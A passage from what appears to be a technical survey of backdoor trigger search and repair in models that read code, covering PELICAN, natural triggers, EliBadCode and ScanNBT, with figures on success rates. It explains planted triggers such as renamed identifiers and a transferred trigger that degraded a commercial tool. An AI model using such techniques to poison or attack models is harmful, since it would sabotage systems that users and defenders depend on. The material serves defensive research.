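The rules of another competition, the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge for image classifiers (*Tracks*), set separate contests for detecting backdoored networks and reconstructing their triggers. The reconstruction contest measured how much the predicted trigger area overlapped with the real one.

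The same measure would work for lists of features. If an Android trigger has ten permissions and a detector returns eight, four of them correct, the two lists contain 14 different permissions. The overlap is 4/14, or 0.29, even if the detector correctly identified the model as backdoored.

The organizers know which triggers they planted, so they could calculate such scores for the security rounds. Outside researchers can now work with some of the formerly hidden models. In September 2025, NIST released the 48 models in the February botnet holdout set, according to the set's record in NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*.

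## Trigger search in models that read code

Trigger reconstruction has worked much better on models that read code than on classifiers of apps or network flows. Code is discrete too, and a program must still run with a trigger in it, so these results are the best evidence that the search can work without continuous inputs such as pixels. But the same searches find strong triggers in unpoisoned models.

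### Searching for whole instructions

*PELICAN* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) looks for short sequences of machine instructions that would cause wrong answers in models nobody has poisoned. These models help analysts understand compiled programs, for example by guessing a function's name or the types of its arguments.

They first tried a method designed for language models, which uses gradients to choose tokens, the small units of text a model reads. In machine code, a token might be an operation like MOV, a bracket, or the name of a register (a storage slot in the processor). On one model, the search returned three MOVs, three opening brackets and four copies of the register name RDX. This string changed the model's answer for more than 90% of functions, but it isn't a valid instruction, much as a flow record can have values that no real connection could produce.

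PELICAN, the researchers' own method, searches a dictionary of 119,640 instructions taken from real programs, with specific numbers replaced by a placeholder. Every candidate is therefore a valid instruction. Trying every sequence of three would take 119,640³, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁵, tests, so PELICAN uses gradients:

1. It converts each instruction into numbers. The model already represents each token as a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. An instruction has at most 17 tokens, so instruction i becomes a 17×768 table, d(i).
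2. For each place in the trigger, it gives every instruction an adjustable score pᵢ. It turns the scores into weights, γᵢ = exp(pᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ), which are all positive and add up to 1.
3. It inserts the weighted average, Σ γᵢ·d(i), at random locations in a set of sample functions and measures the model's error.
4. It uses gradients to adjust the scores so that the error grows, and repeats steps 2 to 4. Ideally, one instruction ends up with a weight of 1.
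5. It keeps the five instructions with the highest scores as candidates.

PELICAN still has the rounding problem described earlier, because a weighted average of several instructions isn't a real instruction, just as an app can't request 0.4 of a permission. Keeping five candidates leaves some room for error when the weights don't converge on a single instruction. The search took about 30 minutes per model.

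Zhang and colleagues tested 15 models on five tasks: finding where functions and instructions begin, recovering argument types, predicting function names, identifying compiler settings and matching similar functions. They report an average success rate of 86.09% for three-instruction triggers, although the figures in their results table average 86.49%. The success rate rose from 64% with one instruction to 95% with seven.

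Three of the 15 models read raw bytes, and the researchers searched those without the dictionary. On the other 12, three-instruction triggers had an average success rate of 84%. The researchers also tested seven of these 12 with a version of the token search restricted to valid instructions. It averaged 43%, compared with 84% for PELICAN on the same seven models.

These rates count any wrong answer as a success, and causing any wrong answer is easier than forcing a chosen label. When the researchers chose the label, triggers of seven instructions succeeded 86% to 94% of the time on five models. Randomly chosen instructions succeeded 0% to 46% of the time.

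### Small triggers in clean models

Patterns like these are natural triggers. For example, the instruction "mov ebx, edx" made a model predict that a function's third argument was an integer. Functions receive their third argument in the register edx, and compilers often copy it to ebx to preserve it. The instruction was therefore common in training functions whose third argument was an integer and rare in others. The model learned to rely on it regardless of what the rest of the function did.

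*Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a model with a backdoor as one that is accurate on normal inputs but mislabels most of them after a single transformation that wouldn't change how a person classifies them. The definition covers both planted and natural triggers because it doesn't depend on how the weakness arose.

The researchers searched 54 clean image and text models from trusted sources and found 315 natural triggers, with at least one in every model. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews made one model misclassify 90% of them. A natural patch covering 0.9% of the picture made an image model misclassify it 94% of the time. For comparison, the paper shows a planted patch from a different model that covered 4.6%.

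A small, effective trigger is therefore weak evidence of tampering. Its value depends on how much more often a search finds such triggers in poisoned models than in clean ones. Suppose a search finds one in 95% of poisoned models and 80% of clean ones, and 1% of all models are poisoned. Finding a trigger then raises the probability that a model is poisoned from 1% to only about 1.2%.

One reply is that a natural trigger is worth fixing anyway. Tao and colleagues compare it to a software bug, which attackers can exploit whether or not anyone put it there on purpose. An attacker may not need access to the target model. Zhang and colleagues found a three-byte trigger by searching one model, then tried it on DeepDi, a commercial tool that finds where functions begin. DeepDi's F1 score, which accounts for both missed functions and false detections, fell from 92% to 17%.

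This is a good reason not to ignore natural triggers. A company deciding whether to use a model may not care where its weaknesses came from, but it still has to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones if it wants to know whether a supplier sabotaged the model or which training files to investigate.

Natural triggers can also be hard to remove. Tao and colleagues retrained an image model on pictures with natural patches that they generated during training. This cut the success rate of such patches from 95% to 27% and lowered accuracy by two percentage points. Triggers that replaced half the picture with part of another one still worked every time.

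### Recovering planted triggers from source-code models

PELICAN's search found effective triggers made of discrete parts, but there were no planted triggers for it to recover. *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested recovery of planted triggers on models that read source code. It combined three model designs, three tasks and three kinds of planted trigger to make 27 backdoored models. The tasks were spotting defects, recognizing duplicated code ("clones") and finding code that matches a written query.

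All the triggers were in the names of functions or variables, which a programmer can change without affecting what the code does. One attack renamed a function to "testo_init", and another, BadCode, added "rb" to a name. The third, AFRAIDOOR, used gradients to compute misleading names.

The researchers' method, EliBadCode, works as follows:

1. It removes tokens that can't appear in a name. For the programming language Java, this leaves 15,838 of the 50,265 tokens that one of the models, CodeBERT, can read. The number of possible five-token triggers falls by a factor of about 320, to 10²¹.
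2. It chooses which name to replace in each code sample. To do this, it hides each name in turn and picks the one that affects the model's loss least.
3. It starts with five random tokens and uses gradients to list 64 promising replacements for each. It then makes 64 new candidates, each with one token replaced, runs the model on them and keeps the best. It repeats this step 100 times.
4. It searches for a trigger for each label and uses an outlier test to pick the likely target.
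5. It removes the trigger's tokens one at a time and discards those that barely affect the loss.

The third step avoids PELICAN's rounding problem because it uses gradients only to choose which tokens to try, and the final comparison is always between real token sequences.

The second step is meant to steer the search away from accidental patterns. In one example, "testo_init" worked wherever the researchers put it, while an accidental pattern worked in only a few places. Choosing an unimportant name cut the search from 52 rounds to 25 but made no difference to the final repair.

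The reconstructions were only partly accurate. Sun and colleagues counted the single-character edits needed to turn the reconstructed trigger into the real one, the ten-character "testo_init". The reconstruction was five edits away on the clone task and six on the defect task. The string "init" alone is also six edits away. Reconstructions from DBS, an earlier method for language models, were 14 edits away on the clone task and 19 on the defect task.

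Even so, the reconstructed triggers were good enough for repair. The researchers added them to clean code with the correct labels and retrained only the last layer of each model. Each range in the table covers the three model designs:

| Planted trigger | Success on defect task, before | After | Success on clone task, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "testo_init" | 98–100% | 0.2–2.4% | 100% | 3.2–5.9% |
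| BadCode | about 100% | 2.0–3.3% | 100% | 5.0–8.1% |
| AFRAIDOOR | 95–96% | 9.7–10.6% | 93–95% | 14–16% |

Accuracy on the defect task fell by less than two percentage points. When the model was retrained on the same amount of clean code without the reconstructed trigger, the "testo_init" backdoor still succeeded at least 92% of the time, so the reconstruction was essential to the repair. In the face-recognition network that Neural Cleanse repaired, however, retraining on clean images accounted for most of the repair.

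The repair was less complete for code search, where the backdoors made code containing the trigger rank higher. The backdoors moved this code from the middle of the results to about the top 10%, and after the repair it was still in about the top 25%.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether EliBadCode could tell 18 backdoored models from six clean ones. It raised no false alarms, while DBS had a false-alarm rate of 50%. With only six clean models, though, this result is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 39%. The paper doesn't explain how the outlier test avoids the two-label problem described earlier, which should affect both the defect and clone tasks.

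### The same search on clean code models

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Code Understanding*, ran EliBadCode's search on unpoisoned code models and found natural triggers throughout the 44 combinations of model, task and target output they tested.

The strongest triggers were on the defect task. They changed UniXcoder's answer 62% of the time in one direction and 74% in the other. The rates were 18% and 57% for CodeBERT, and 3% and 10% for CodeT5. On code summarization and repair, the triggers produced the chosen word or symbol only 1% to 22% of the time. Planted triggers succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the defect task in all three models.

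In these tests, a defender could therefore have separated planted from natural triggers by requiring a success rate of, for example, 90%. That threshold would wrongly flag the clean Android classifiers described earlier, which had natural triggers that worked more than 99% of the time. Natural triggers in code may also get stronger if the search allows longer ones, as they did in PELICAN's tests.

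Chen and colleagues also found that planted triggers shifted the activations in CodeBERT's last layer almost three times as far as natural triggers did. Inputs with planted triggers formed a separate cluster, while inputs with natural triggers stayed mixed in with ordinary ones. This difference might help a defender judge whether someone planted a reconstructed trigger, but the researchers didn't build a detector based on it.

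Natural triggers came mainly from the training data. In the code-search task, one trigger for queries containing "file" consisted of the tokens "align", "FN", "loads", "sam" and "filename". The word "filename" was unusually common in code whose description mentioned files, and removing it weakened the trigger much more than removing any other token. Changing training settings, such as the learning rate or the number of passes over the data, had little effect on natural triggers in the defect task.

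If natural triggers come from the data, a clean reference model trained on similar data should have many of the same ones. Tao and colleagues found this with image models. They trained three models on different random 80% samples of the same dataset, and natural triggers found in one model worked 81% to 96% of the time in the others. A trigger that works only on the suspect model is therefore more likely to be planted. This isn't proof, because Chen and colleagues found that natural triggers often weakened when transferred to a model with a different design.

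Retraining with the reconstructed triggers, as EliBadCode does, also removed natural triggers. On the defect task, retraining cut their success rate from 68% to 1% in UniXcoder and from 38% to 2% in CodeBERT, with no loss of accuracy. But the researchers tested the repaired models on the same triggers they had used to repair them. They acknowledge that any triggers the search missed could still work almost as well as before.

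To find more natural triggers, Chen and colleagues developed ScanNBT, which restarts the search whenever it stops improving and excludes the tokens it has already found. On one version of the defect task, 93% of the tokens in its triggers were distinct, compared with 21% for EliBadCode, and the search took about as long. Chen and colleagues tested ScanNBT only on clean models, but the same approach might uncover a planted trigger when the search finds natural ones first. It could not fully recover a planted trigger that shared a token with an earlier result.

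Some strong features are also legitimate evidence. Chen and colleagues give the example of strcpy, which copies text without checking whether it fits in the available memory, so a defect detector should give it weight. They consider a feature a problem only when the model relies on it far more than the evidence justifies, and admit this boundary isn't always clear.

### Why apps and flow records may be harder to search

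Most security classifiers have no obvious counterpart to the dictionary in PELICAN or the token filter in EliBadCode. The filter only cut the number of tokens to about a third, but when Sun and colleagues removed it in one test, the search no longer found a useful trigger, and the backdoor still worked 100% of the time after the repair. A search over apps or flows could fail in the same way without a good method for excluding impossible candidates.

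Rules about valid code are mostly local, which makes the search easier. An instruction's validity depends on its own few tokens, so PELICAN can collect valid instructions in a dictionary once and reuse them in any program. The rules for flow records link many columns, so a dictionary for them would have to list edits to packets, such as delaying the third packet by 10 milliseconds, and the search would have to recompute each flow's record after an edit.

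Android apps are an intermediate case. A dictionary could list pieces of working code and all the features each one adds, including side effects. The code that Yang and colleagues collected from benign apps suggests this is feasible, although the side effects would vary between apps.

Code models also have embeddings, which represent every token as a vector in the same space, and replacing any token with another counts as one change. A flow record mixes milliseconds, bytes, packet counts and protocol codes, so whoever designs the search has to decide whether 50 extra milliseconds is a larger change than two extra packets. Yes/no app features don't have this problem. EliBadCode's method of testing gradient-suggested changes on real inputs could work on a neural network that takes these features as input, though not directly on decision trees.

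Trigger search in code can also make use of position, because a name or instruction can appear in many places in a program. EliBadCode can therefore look for triggers that work even where the model is least sensitive. This isn't possible with a feature vector, where a permission or flow duration always occupies the same place.

The planted triggers in these tests were also short. EliBadCode's search used five tokens, and its repairs became slightly less effective when the real trigger had seven or ten tokens. The selective Android triggers described earlier had 17 to 47 features and worked mainly on one malware family. Even for code, current searches handle only triggers made of tokens. Chen and colleagues point out that these searches can't reliably reconstruct a trigger based on a program's structure, such as an unusual arrangement of loops.

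Classifiers that read raw bytes are the most promising targets for these methods. With its second-smallest trigger size, PELICAN's byte search succeeded 96% to nearly 100% of the time on the three models that read bytes. It placed the trigger bytes where the program would never execute them. But those models predict where a function or instruction begins, which depends largely on nearby bytes. A malware classifier such as MalConv classifies a whole file, and the strongest backdoor that D'Onghia and colleagues planted in it had no fixed byte string to find. Zhang and colleagues left network traffic out of their study because adding a trigger without disrupting the traffic would require a completely different technique.
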